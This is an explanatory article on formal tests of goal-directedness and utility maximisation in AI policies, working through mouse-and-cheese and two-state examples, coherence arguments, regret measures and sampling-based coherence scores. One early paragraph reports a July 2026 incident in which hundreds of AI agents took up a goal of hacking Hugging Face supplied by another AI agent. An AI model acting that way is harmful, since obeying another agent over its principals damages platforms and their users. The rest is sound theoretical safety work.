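# Testing whether an AI policy behaves like a utility maximiser when its behaviour is not optimal

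## What it means to test a policy for utility maximisation

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation a system can meet. Testing a policy for utility maximisation means looking for a utility function, a numerical score for how events turn out, under which the policy does well. Researchers in machine learning, philosophy and AI safety have proposed several such tests as measures of goal-directedness, which is how well a policy can be described as pursuing some utility function. The strictest tests pass only a policy that does as well as possible. Real animals and machines make mistakes, so the designer of a usable test must decide how many mistakes to allow and of what kind.

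Suppose a mouse walks through ten rooms in a fixed order. Each room has two doors with cheese behind one of them, and the mouse finds the cheese in eight rooms. This count alone is not enough to determine whether the mouse is seeking cheese. It may be seeking cheese and have chosen the wrong door twice. But if eight of the ten pieces are behind left-hand doors, a mouse that always turns left and has no interest in cheese also finds eight. A mouse that picks doors at random finds five on average, but occasionally finds eight.

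### Policies, rewards and regret

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the ten-room example, the state is the room, the actions are the two doors, and either door leads to the next room. A deterministic policy fixes one door for each room, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A policy can also involve chance, for example by taking the cheese door with probability 0.8.

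A reward function assigns a number to each state or transition, here 1 for a door with cheese and 0 for a door without. The utility of a sequence of events is the sum of its rewards, which here is the number of cheeses. Expected utility is the average utility over any randomness in the environment or the policy. The mouse that takes the cheese door with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 8, the same as a mouse that finds exactly eight cheeses every time.

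An optimal policy has the highest expected utility attainable. With cheese as the reward there is only one, which takes the cheese door in all ten rooms. Regret is the expected utility that a policy gives up compared with an optimal one, so the eight-cheese mouse has a regret of 2. Normalised regret divides this by the gap between the best policy and the worst:

normalised regret = (best − actual) / (best − worst) = (10 − 8) / (10 − 0) = 0.2

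How small this number must be before a policy counts as nearly optimal is a further choice.

Many models also discount future rewards. They multiply a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so the utility becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The ten-room example has no discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.9, all ten cheeses together would be worth about 6.51, and two mice that each find eight cheeses could have different regret. A mouse that misses the first two loses 1.9, a normalised regret of 0.29, while a mouse that misses the last two loses about 0.82, a normalised regret of 0.13.

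Discounting becomes hard to avoid when a process never ends, as in the second example. A system is in state A or state B and can stay or switch at each step, which gives four deterministic policies. The example has no fixed reward function, so suppose that every step ending in B earns 1, every step ending in A earns 0, and γ = 0.9. A system that ends every step in B then earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

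| Policy | In A | In B | Utility starting from A | Utility starting from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| Settle in A | stay | move | 0 | 0 |
| Settle in B | move | stay | 10 | 10 |
| Shuttle | move | move | 5.26 | 4.74 |

Settling in B is the only policy that is optimal from both starting points. Staying put has no regret from B and the largest possible regret from A, so a statement about regret needs to specify a starting state or an average over several. Most people would probably say that a system that settles in B has a goal and that one that moves back and forth forever does not. Whether a formal test gives the same answers depends on which reward functions its designer allows.

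### The dispute over coherence

Interest in such tests comes largely from arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Many of these arguments assume that a very capable system that pursues a goal will tend to achieve it, so people are likely to lose if the goal conflicts with what they want. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, holds that it is already useful to describe AI agents in terms of goals. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. A sceptic could describe the same events as programs acting on text in their input. Levine agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, but thinks the sceptic about AI agents should be answered with definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either one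 or its absence.

People disagree about whether future AI systems will pursue goals, and much of the disagreement concerns coherence arguments. These start from the observation that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of values will sometimes give up resources for no benefit. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with added morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more access than it had for $5. According to coherence arguments, an agent avoids such losses by giving consistent numerical values to the things it cares about and maximising their expected sum. Some people have concluded that advanced AI will therefore be goal-directed, and hence dangerous if its goals are wrong.

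The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion does not follow, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. In Grace's reconstruction of the objection, even a creature that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore does not help predict what it will do. Since plenty of behaviour is harmless, it does not show that the system is dangerous either.

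Grace accepts the logical point but thinks it settles less than people suppose. She argues that a pressure towards coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that a system is not coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour afterwards, since coherence is a relation between behaviour and the preferences and beliefs that produce it. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are enjoying each other's company, while the couple in the second are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their quarrel.

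Similarly, an AI system with conflicting preferences might revise them, its designers or its training might remove the conflict, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace guesses that after such changes, a system usually wants roughly what it wanted before but wastes less effort pursuing it, which would make it more goal-directed. She acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from the site that published her essay, also grants that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness.

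A better test would be useful whether Shah or Grace is right. If Shah is right, "maximises some utility function" is too weak a condition to be worth checking, and a useful measure has to pick out something narrower. If Grace is right, systems under pressure to become coherent should score higher on that narrower measure over time, and researchers could check whether they do. The parked cars also show that a short observation can miss differences between policies. An observer who watches for ten minutes will give both cars the same score, although their complete policies, which cover what happens after the quarrel, are different.

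### Attributing goals in order to predict

Most measures of goal-directedness build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, an observer predicts from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing works as its makers intended. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable by this third strategy.

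One objection to the strategy is that it works on everything. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this attribution gives observers no predictive power they lacked before, because they already knew the lectern would stand still and chose its "desires" to match. In chess, the strategy does help with prediction. A player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so assuming that the opponent wants to win greatly reduces the number of likely moves, even when it does not single out one. Observers are free to use the strategy or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

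The hypothesis "the mouse takes the door with cheese" correctly predicts the mouse's choice in eight rooms out of ten, while a coin flip would be correct in five on average. This is some evidence that the mouse has a goal. But if the mouse always turns left, the rule "it takes the left door" is correct in all ten rooms, and knowing where the cheese is doesn't improve the prediction. An experimenter could distinguish between the two hypotheses by moving the cheese and running the mouse again.

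*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. Its example is also a mouse, which sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it or away. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a given utility function to the extent that assuming the agent optimises that function predicts the decision better than chance. Goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree, which fits Levine's remark that agency ranges from thermostats, which pursue a temperature, to chess engines, which plan many moves ahead.

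Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent, instead of building on prediction. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly and has to form beliefs about it. Their check requires the system's internal states to encode such beliefs and its actions to be optimal given those beliefs and the goal. This has the advantage of looking inside the system, which is where Grace's two couples differ. But the check only gives a yes or no answer, and a system fails it by taking a single suboptimal action.

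### Three ways of falling short

Dennett tells the observer to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. He grants that nobody is perfectly rational or immune to fatigue and malfunction, but sets aside the question of how to revise. Datteri (2026) describes critics' objection that the stance assumes too much rationality. They point out that people often fail at tasks such as the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, yet no one concludes that they have no minds.

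A system with a goal can behave suboptimally because of random errors, limited knowledge or computation, or systematic bias. Any of these could explain the eight cheeses.

A mouse prone to slips knows where the cheese is but sometimes takes the wrong door at random. If it runs the rooms again, it will make mistakes in different places. This kind of failure is the easiest to model because it requires only a probability of error.

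A mouse with limited knowledge might get the first two rooms wrong, learn that the cheese gives off a smell, and get the remaining eight right, so all its errors come at the start. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that methods for inferring preferences from behaviour usually assume the agent is approximately optimal, which is false while it is still learning its environment. Limited computation also causes errors. A system may know every relevant fact and still be unable to work out the best plan, so it will do worse on larger problems even though its goal has not changed.

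Systematic bias produces errors in a consistent direction. A mouse that wants cheese but avoids brightly lit doors will miss the same two pieces on every run. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object to treating all human error as random noise, because much of it comes from persistent false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as time inconsistency (preferring a larger, later reward in advance but choosing a smaller one when it is close). They modelled planners with false beliefs and time-inconsistent preferences, and inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid. The inferences resembled those of human judges, who also explained odd choices by false beliefs and strong temptations. But when only a few actions were observed, several combinations of preference, belief and bias often fitted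 them.

Language models show the same pattern. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. One set of mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of its runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. There were few such moves, and some would have gone that way by chance, but the model also picked up the key in 17% of runs. An observer who treated every error as random would miss this attraction to the key.

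An error model is an assumption about how an agent with a given goal departs from optimal behaviour. Every test that tolerates mistakes contains one, if only implicitly. A test that only counts cheeses does not distinguish between the mouse that slips, the mouse that is still learning and the mouse that avoids light. A test based on random slips may rate the light-avoiding mouse as less goal-directed than it is, or attribute to it a second goal of staying in the dark. The second description is not obviously wrong, since a lasting aversion to light and a goal of avoiding light can produce identical behaviour.

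### Which goal, and how far a goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's preferences from its actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes the standard set-up, in which a reward function represents the preferences, a policy represents the behaviour, and a behavioural model relates the two. The usual assumption is that the agent is optimal, or optimal apart from noise. A wrong reward function does no harm when the goal is only to imitate an expert and the imitation is good, but finding out what the agent actually prefers requires the right one.

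Identifying an agent's goal is difficult even when the agent certainly has one. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify the goal if the agent sees its whole environment, behaves optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can freely design those environments. They do not expect agents built on language models to meet these conditions.

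Measures of goal-directedness estimate *to what extent* a system is optimising a goal. MacDermott and colleagues, who set out to measure this, distinguish it from *which* goal the system is optimising, the concern of inverse reinforcement learning. In practice the two questions overlap. If the goal is unknown, measuring the extent requires searching through candidate goals for the one that fits best, with an error model to define fit. But identifying the best-fitting goal doesn't establish how far the system is optimising it. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes a goal will find one even for the lectern, most likely a reward for standing still, and the reward function alone won't show that attributing this goal to the lectern is uninformative.

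## Exact optimality as the test

A policy passes the strict test if it is exactly optimal for some utility function. How informative a pass is depends on which utility functions the tester considers. If the tester considers all of them, a pass is uninformative because every policy passes.

### Why the unrestricted test is empty

Take any deterministic policy π and define a reward over pairs of a state and an action:

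R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π earns 1 at every step. No step can pay more, so π is optimal.

Departing from π in any state loses a reward of 1 and gains nothing later, so no other policy does as well from every starting state. If a policy chooses actions at random, the tester can reward every action it sometimes takes. In the two-state example, the construction for the shuttling policy gives a reward of 1 for each move and 0 for each stay, so moving back and forth forever is optimal. The same construction makes Shah's twitching creature a utility maximiser.

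*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) credits the general result to Leike and colleagues, who proved it in 2018 for policies and rewards that can depend on the whole history. The paper adds a similar construction for policies and rewards that depend only on the present situation.

The result concerns only which policy ranks first. A reward function ranks all the policies in an environment, and Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Abel and colleagues that some rankings fit no reward function of the ordinary kind. In the first two rooms of the ten-room example, no rewards on the doors can rank left-left above right-left and also right-right above left-right, because both comparisons depend only on which door in the first room has the higher reward. A tester who knew a system's second and third choices could therefore check whether any reward function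 fits the ranking. Usually, though, the tester sees only one policy, and there is always a reward function that makes that policy optimal.

### Rewards on states and outcomes

The obvious remedy is to stop the tester from rewarding actions directly. Suppose that in the two-state example the reward depends only on the state where a step ends. If one state has a higher reward than the other, the only optimal policy is to settle in that state. If the rewards are equal, all four policies are optimal. Staying put and shuttling are therefore optimal only for a system that is indifferent between the two states, so they fail the test once the tester also rules out total indifference.

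*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers the full set of optimal policies for a reward function over states. It shows that in general some sets of policies cannot arise in this way, and that those that can arise imply consistent preferences over the chances of reaching different states. In the two-state example, only three of the fifteen possible sets arise: settling in A alone, settling in B alone, and all four policies together.

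The same work shows that if a set of policies is optimal for some state reward at some discount factor, it is also optimal for another state reward when the system looks only one step ahead. The second reward function can assign each state its long-run value under the first. A tester using state rewards can still reject shuttling, but a pass does not show how far ahead the system plans.

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, places the reward further away, at the end of the process. In one of his examples, a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn offers four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1, and only the final number earns anything. The value of holding a number partway through is the best final score that the player can still reach. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 on turn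 5 has to equal the largest of the values of those four numbers on turn 6. In general,

V(s, t) = max over actions of V(s′, t + 1)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. This is a Bellman equation, the standard equation linking the value of a state to the values of its successors, with the usual term for immediate reward left out. The goal enters only at the last step. A tester can check the equation at every earlier step without knowing what the goal is.

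Wentworth tests a policy by asking whether any values that satisfy this equation also fit the policy's choices. Suppose a system can keep what it has or swap it, and it swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. To fit these choices, a carrot must be worth at least as much as a cookie, a pizza at least as much as a carrot, and a cookie at least as much as a pizza, which is possible only if all three are worth the same.

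Wentworth gives two ways to deal with such ties. A tester can require a system to choose at random between equally good options, so a system that always makes the same choice cannot be indifferent between them. Or the tester can let the system break ties in any way and exclude only the case where every outcome has the same value. In the ten-room example, the test's result depends heavily on which rule is used. Suppose the state includes the number of cheeses found so far and only the final number matters, while the mouse still chooses its door based only on the room it is in.

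Under the lenient rule, all 1,024 policies pass. A mouse that leaves only the cheese in rooms 3 and 7 always takes the last three pieces, so it is optimal for the goal of ending with at least three. A mouse that leaves the last piece is optimal for ending with at most nine. In general, taking the last m pieces is optimal for "at least m", and leaving the last m pieces is optimal for "at most 10 − m". Under the strict rule, the only policies that pass are taking every piece and leaving every piece. If a mouse takes the last piece however many it already has, more cheese must always be better, so it must take all the others too. By the same reasoning, a mouse that leaves the last piece must leave them all.

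*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, also by Wentworth, uses the lenient rule and describes exactly which policies fail. Suppose a system could go to either X or Y from each of two states, and it picks X from one and Y from the other. Both choices can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value, and the final states the policy reaches from them must then have equal value too. Several such conflicts can form a chain of equalities. If the chain includes every final state, all outcomes have the same value and the policy fails. Otherwise, the tester can sort the final states into groups of equal value and rank the groups to agree with the policy's choices, which gives a goal for which the policy is optimal.

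Wentworth uses his theorem to answer the objection that every policy maximises some utility function. He argues that coherence concerns utility over something specific, here the final state, and that the objection holds only if the tester can also assign utility to what happens along the way. The argument is sound, but the test can still be very easy to pass. In an environment with ten final states, a policy that always avoids the tenth is optimal for the goal of avoiding it, even if its choices among the other nine are inconsistent.

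The structure of the environment can also make the theorem's condition trivial to satisfy. A language model writes text by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far, two different texts of the same length can never grow into the same text, so no two states offer the same pair of next steps and no conflict can occur. Every model that always picks the same next token after a given text therefore passes. The tester can construct a goal for such a model by giving a finished text a higher value the fewer times it departs from what the model would have written, which is a version of the trick from the start of this section.

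The theorem also assumes that the system can see which state it is in, and Wentworth says the proof fails without this assumption. Placing all value on the final state also rules out some ordinary goals. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a man who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to behave honourably the whole time. His second aim concerns every step he takes, so a tester who allows only final outcomes cannot represent it.

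### A score instead of a verdict

Another possibility is to allow rewards on every transition but require the reward function to be simple. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, start from this idea, but point out that policies and reward functions do not match up one to one. Many different rewards can make the same policy optimal, and several policies can tie for best under a single reward function. They therefore count. Their score, which they call coherence, compares two ways of drawing a policy at random:

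- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a deterministic policy, with every policy equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) first draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, independently and uniformly, and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards.

The score of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = P(π | URS) × (number of policies)

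A score of 2 means that π is twice as common among policies optimal for random rewards as among policies picked at random. Scores average 1 across all the policies in an environment, so one policy can score above 1 only if another scores below 1. Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 is a convenience, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal.

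Computing P(π | URS) by repeated sampling is impractical even in small environments. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, so thousands of draws will usually miss the policy of interest altogether. The solution that Xu, Ngo and Soto adopt is to train a classifier. They toss a coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and train the classifier to estimate the probability P that a given policy came from URS. By Bayes' rule,

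P = ½ P(π | URS) / [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)]

The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π | UPS) then gives

P = G / (G + 1), and so G = P / (1 − P)

If the classifier gives a policy's two possible sources equal probability, P is ½ and the score is 1. If it gives URS a probability of 80%, the score is 4. The derivation is exact, but it assumes that the classifier's probability is correct for the particular policy. A classifier that uses only a few features of a policy can at best estimate the average score of all policies that share those features.

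To favour simple goals, the paper replaces URS with uniform sparsity sampling (USS). In an environment with N transitions, USS draws a whole number k between 1 and N, gives random rewards to k transitions chosen at random, and sets the rest to zero. It then picks an optimal policy as before. On average, about half of the transitions carry a reward. Comparing USS with UPS tests for optimality and sparsity together, while comparing it with URS isolates sparsity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses the same ratios to measure goal-directedness, and both papers extend them to suboptimal policies.

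### Scores in the two small examples

The two-state example is small enough to calculate the scores exactly. UPS gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4. With random rewards on states, A and B are equally likely to have the higher reward, so each settling policy has a probability of 1/2 under URS and a score of 2. Staying put and shuttling score 0. For a settling policy, an ideal classifier would output P = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, so P / (1 − P) is also 2.

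With rewards on transitions, the four random numbers are a for staying in A, b for staying in B, c for moving from A to B and d for moving back. When γ is close to 1, the system does best by joining the loop with the highest average reward per step. These averages are a for staying in A, b for staying in B and (c + d)/2 for shuttling between them, so shuttling is optimal when (c + d)/2 is larger than both a and b.

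Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 does not affect the comparison. If m is (c + d)/2, the chance that a and b both fall below m is m². The probability of shuttling under URS is the average of m², which is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24 because m has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/24. The two settling policies share the remaining 17/24 equally. Staying put would require a and b to be practically equal, so its probability approaches 0. Dividing by 1/4 gives scores of 17/12 for each settling policy, 7/6 for shuttling and 0 for staying put. Shuttling, the circular policy that failed with state rewards, now scores above average.

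Sparse rewards favour shuttling even more. Suppose that only one transition carries a reward (k = 1). If it is a positive reward for moving from A to B, or from B to A, the best plan is to shuttle, because the system has to return before it can collect the reward again. If it is a penalty for staying in A or for staying in B, shuttling is one of two optimal policies. With ties broken at random, shuttling has a probability of 3/8, each settling policy 1/4 and staying put 1/8. For k = 2, 3 and 4, the same reasoning with γ close to 1 gives shuttling probabilities of 1/3, 29/96 and 7/24. The average over the four values of k is 125/384, a score of about 1.30.

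| Policy | State rewards | Transition rewards, γ near 1 | Transition rewards, γ = 0.9 | Sparse transition rewards, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Settle in A | 2 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Settle in B | 2 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.30 |

Under USS, shuttling has the highest score of the four. This is reasonable, since a delivery van that earns money for each trip from A to B should shuttle, but it means that sparsity cannot replace the restriction to states. Discounting also affects the scores. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so each choice depends on which of two random numbers is larger, and with dense transition rewards all four policies score 1.

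The ten-room example behaves in this way at every discount factor. Suppose the rewards for the 20 doors are drawn independently at random. Both doors in a room lead to the same next room, so the optimal policy always takes the door with the higher reward, and each door is the better one half the time. Every policy therefore has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 under URS, the same as under UPS, and scores 1, whether the mouse finds all ten cheeses, finds eight or always turns left. Sparse rewards do not separate the policies either, because swapping the two doors of a room leaves the sampling procedure unchanged and any policy can be turned into any other through such swaps.

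The score depends on how actions affect which states the system can reach later, and in the ten rooms actions have no effect on this. To credit the mouse with seeking cheese, a tester has to treat "cheese" as a more plausible goal than an arbitrary list of doors, and neither URS nor USS makes that distinction.

### Random environments

Xu, Ngo and Soto tested their classifier on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that led back to it. The researchers drew sparse rewards by USS, solved half of the MDPs for optimal policies and drew random policies for the other half. The classifier had to tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing any rewards.

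The comparison covered three sets of features. The first was the raw description of the policy, the transitions and the discount factor. The second recorded, for each starting state, how many steps the policy took to enter a loop and how long the loop was. The third counted the self-loops, meaning states where the policy stays forever, and the "out-arrows", meaning states directly reachable from states the policy visits. This third set drew on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which showed that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

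Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random, and those with more out-arrows were more likely to be optimal. Combining the features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression. Xu, Ngo and Soto say, with weak confidence, that the directions of these correlations match what one would expect if coherent policies preserve their options.

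The self-loops also have a more mundane explanation. A random policy picks a staying action in at least a quarter of the states on average, so in these environments it has two or three separate places to get stuck. An optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.9 usually gives up some reward now to reach a better loop, and many starting states lead to the same one. In the two-state example, the policy with two self-loops is staying put, which scores lowest or ties for lowest in every column of the table. The classifier may be detecting little more than whether a policy leaves poor states for better ones, which is a sign of planning but only part of what people mean by having a goal.

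The same features could not separate USS policies from URS policies. The two procedures gave very similar results in these environments, and the authors suspect they would need more complicated environments or a better classifier to see the effect of sparsity.

The measure also did poorly in environments with less structure. Xu and Rivera used MDPs in which each action leads to every state with randomly chosen probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions, solved for the optimal policy of each, and found that these policies were spread almost uniformly. The most frequent policy appeared between one and three times, and sparser rewards did not make the spread less even. Deterministic MDPs with random transitions gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

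A likely reason is that when every action can send the system to many different states, choices have little lasting effect and the immediate reward determines most of them, much as in the ten rooms. However, the sample could have revealed only strong concentration. If these MDPs also had 10 states and 4 actions, and the optimal policies were spread evenly over a tenth of the million or so possible policies, the most frequent one would be expected to appear only three or four times, so scores of around 10 for some policies would be hard to rule out.

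### Clean theorems and fragile verdicts

A test for exact optimality does not require the tester to choose how much regret to tolerate. Once the tester has decided where rewards can go and how to treat ties, a policy is either optimal for an admissible reward function or it is not. Wentworth can therefore describe precisely which policies fail, and the scores in the two-state example can be exact. The URS score also depends on the chosen distribution of rewards and discount factor.

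The drawback is that tiny differences in reward can change the result of the test. Xu and Rivera give the example of a system that starts in A and earns a high reward by going through B to C, with two equally good routes from A to B. Adding a very small reward to one route makes half of the optimal policies suboptimal, although they still earn almost the maximum reward. In the ten rooms, all 1,024 policies are optimal if no door leads to any reward. Putting a thousandth of a cheese behind one door of the first room leaves 512 optimal policies, and doing the same in all ten rooms leaves one. The other 1,023 policies then fail the test, although the worst of them misses only a hundredth of a cheese.

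Random slips cause a further problem. UPS and URS draw only deterministic policies, so the policy of a mouse that takes the cheese door with probability 0.999 has probability zero under both, and its score is 0/0. This mouse has an expected total of 9.99, but if cheese is the only admissible goal, it fails the yes-or-no test just as a mouse that finds no cheese does.

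## What counts as nearly optimal

A policy passes a tolerant test if it falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. The mouse that takes the cheese door with probability 0.999 should pass any sensible version of the test. But a designer can measure the shortfall in lost utility or in wrong choices, or can define near-optimal policies by the process that produces them. The same policy can be nearly optimal under one of these definitions and far from optimal under another.

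One way to check any test of near-optimality is to multiply the utility function by a positive number, or add the same constant to every total, and see whether the result changes. Neither change affects any comparison between policies, even when chance is involved. A mouse wants the same thing whether an observer counts its cheese in grams or pieces, and whether or not it gets five free pieces after every walk. If either change alters the test's result, that result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units or zero point.

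The constant has to be added to the total reward rather than to each individual reward. In the ten rooms, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But where a policy can end the process early, adding 1 to every reward favours policies that keep going, which changes the goal.

### Lost utility

The most direct definition allows a fixed loss c:

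best − actual ≤ c

With c = 2, the eight-cheese mouse passes. Adding a constant to the utility function does not change the loss, but rescaling the function does. If each piece weighs 5 grams and utility is the weight in grams, the same mouse loses 10 and fails. A tester who uses a fixed loss must therefore fix the scale, for example by limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1. That limit was only a convenience under the strict test, but it helps decide which policies pass once the test allows a tolerance.

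The tester could instead ask for a fixed percentage of the optimum:

actual ≥ m × best

The eight-cheese mouse reaches 80% of the optimum whether we count cheese in pieces or grams. But if every mouse receives 90 free pieces at the end, it has 98 out of 100, and a mouse that finds no cheese reaches 90%. Negative totals cause a worse problem. If each room instead subtracts 2 from the mouse's total, every total falls by 20. The optimum is then −10 and the eight-cheese mouse has −12, which is 120% of the optimum. Requiring at least 90% of the optimum would mean requiring a total of at least −9, which even the perfect mouse can't reach.

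Normalised regret avoids both problems. An added constant cancels out of each difference, and a scale factor cancels when one difference is divided by the other, so the eight-cheese mouse has a normalised regret of 0.2 in all these cases. However, normalised regret depends on the worst available policy. If the first room had a third door leading to a trap that takes away 90 pieces, the worst total would be −90, and the gap between best and worst would grow from 10 to 100. The eight-cheese mouse's normalised regret would drop to 0.02 without any change in its behaviour. A mouse that avoided the trap but found no cheese would have a normalised regret of only 0.1. Normalised regret is also undefined when every policy earns the same, because the gap is then zero.

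### Wrong choices

A tester can check whether the policy takes an optimal action in all but a small fraction of states, without using utility totals. Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the result, because the same actions remain optimal. But this test gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is.

Suppose a hiker wants to reach a hut. The map has 100 places. Ten form a path along a cliff edge, and the other 90 lie in a meadow that leads to the start of the path. On the path, the hiker can keep walking or step over the edge. In the meadow, the hiker can head for the path or away from it. Reaching the hut is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, with no discounting.

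One policy is correct everywhere except at the last place before the hut, where it steps over the edge, so it is wrong in only 1% of states but loses everything from every starting place. A second policy is correct on the path and wrong in all 90 meadow places, but a hiker who follows it from the start of the path never enters the meadow and loses nothing. A test that allows mistakes in 5% of states passes the first policy and fails the second. Averaging over all 100 starting places raises the second policy's normalised regret to 0.9, which is still below the first policy's 1.

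An epsilon-greedy policy picks at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action, so its mistakes are spread over time rather than fixed in particular states. A random pick between two doors is right half the time, so the mouse that takes the cheese door with probability 0.8 has ε = 0.4. Units again make no difference, but the same ε can lead to very different losses. With ε = 0.02 and two actions, 1% of choices are wrong. In the ten rooms, the mouse loses a tenth of a piece on average, a normalised regret of 0.01. On the cliff path, the hiker has to make ten correct choices in a row and succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the path had 100 places, the probability would be 0.37.

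Soft-optimal policies make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum covers all the actions a′ available in s. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the policy is random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimum. For the mouse, β = ln 4 (about 1.39) gives the cheese door a probability of 4/5. If one room holds five pieces instead of one, the mouse takes the correct door there with probability 1,024/1,025. An epsilon-greedy mouse with ε = 0.4 would still miss those five pieces 20% of the time.

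Rescaling the utility function changes the probabilities the formula gives, although adding a constant does not. If a piece of cheese counts as 2, the mouse with β = ln 4 takes the cheese door with probability 16/17, unless the tester also halves β. A rationality of 1.39 is therefore meaningless without the scale of the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues build their measure on the maximum causal entropy framework, which uses soft-optimal policies like this one.

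### Training that stops early

The last candidate definition counts a policy as nearly optimal if a learning algorithm produces it on the way to the optimum. This seems realistic, since many AI systems come from training that was stopped before it reached the optimum. Whether a change of units affects which policies qualify depends on the algorithm.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy a learner ends up with. Suppose a learner is in a room with two doors, one of which has cheese behind it. Its reward estimate for each door starts at zero. It replaces an estimate with the reward it finds, and it always takes the door with the higher estimate. If cheese earns 2 and an empty door earns 1, a learner that opens the empty door first records a 1, which beats the zero for the other door, so it never finds the cheese. If we subtract 2 from both rewards, cheese earns 0 and an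 empty door earns −1, so the learner switches to the cheese door after one visit to the empty one. Multiplying both rewards by a positive number would not affect this learner, but it does affect algorithms that adjust a policy in proportion to the reward, because larger rewards then mean larger steps.

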